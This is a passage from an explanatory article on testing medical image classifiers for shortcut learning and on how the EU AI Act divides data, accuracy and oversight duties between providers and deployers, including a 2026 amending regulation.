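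Their proposal is about fairness, but it also suits the X-ray cases well. Indiana's radiologists could submit outpatient X-rays, and emergency doctors could submit X-rays of collapsed lungs without chest tubes. Neither group would need to know how the network works or which shortcut it uses.

Lopez-Paz and colleagues acknowledge that people outside a bank, for example, cannot usually query its loan system, and that someone could fabricate a test to make a system fail. Contributors may also want incompatible things, so it may be impossible for a system to pass one test without failing another. The proposal would make such a conflict visible, but the parties would still have to decide whose requirement prevails.

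### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The European Union's AI Act limits what the parties can negotiate. It distinguishes providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, from deployers, who use it in their work. For systems it classes as high-risk, Article 10 requires providers to use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The data must also take account of the setting where people will use the system. The provider is responsible for how the data are labelled and must look for harmful biases and gaps. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use.

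Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. Deployers who control the input data must ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. The provider defines that purpose, so the law makes the provider write down part of the task. If the instructions limited the pneumonia classifier to inpatients, a hospital that used it to screen outpatients would breach its duty to follow them. If the provider had offered the classifier for all adults, the provider would be responsible for the lack of outpatient data.

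The articles do not specify which test a provider should use to show that a system's accuracy is appropriate. Technical standards are supposed to help with such questions, but they are late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, gives this delay as one reason for its changes. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The National Law Review lists medical devices among these products, so a commercial pneumonia classifier would probably come under the later date.

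The amending regulation also recognises that deployers' actions can cause harmful bias. Providers of high-risk systems could already process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to find and correct such bias, and the regulation allows deployers to do the same. A hospital could then check whether a classifier works equally well for patients of different ethnic groups, which the provider may be unable to do without that hospital's records.
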